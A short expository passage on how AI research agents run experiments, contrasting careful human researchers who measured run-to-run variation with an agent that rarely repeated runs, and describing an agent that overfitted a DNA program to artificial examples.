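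When the remaining uncertainty comes from chance, an agent can reduce it only by repeating the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the strongest human researchers in their study first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it could easily have mistaken luck for progress.

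The experiment also has to measure what the agent is meant to improve. In one of Smith's runs, the agent kept improving its program's score on a small set of artificial examples. On real DNA, the program's score first rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, as the agent fitted the program too closely to the artificial examples. More experiments on those examples would have made the agent more confident in a worse program.
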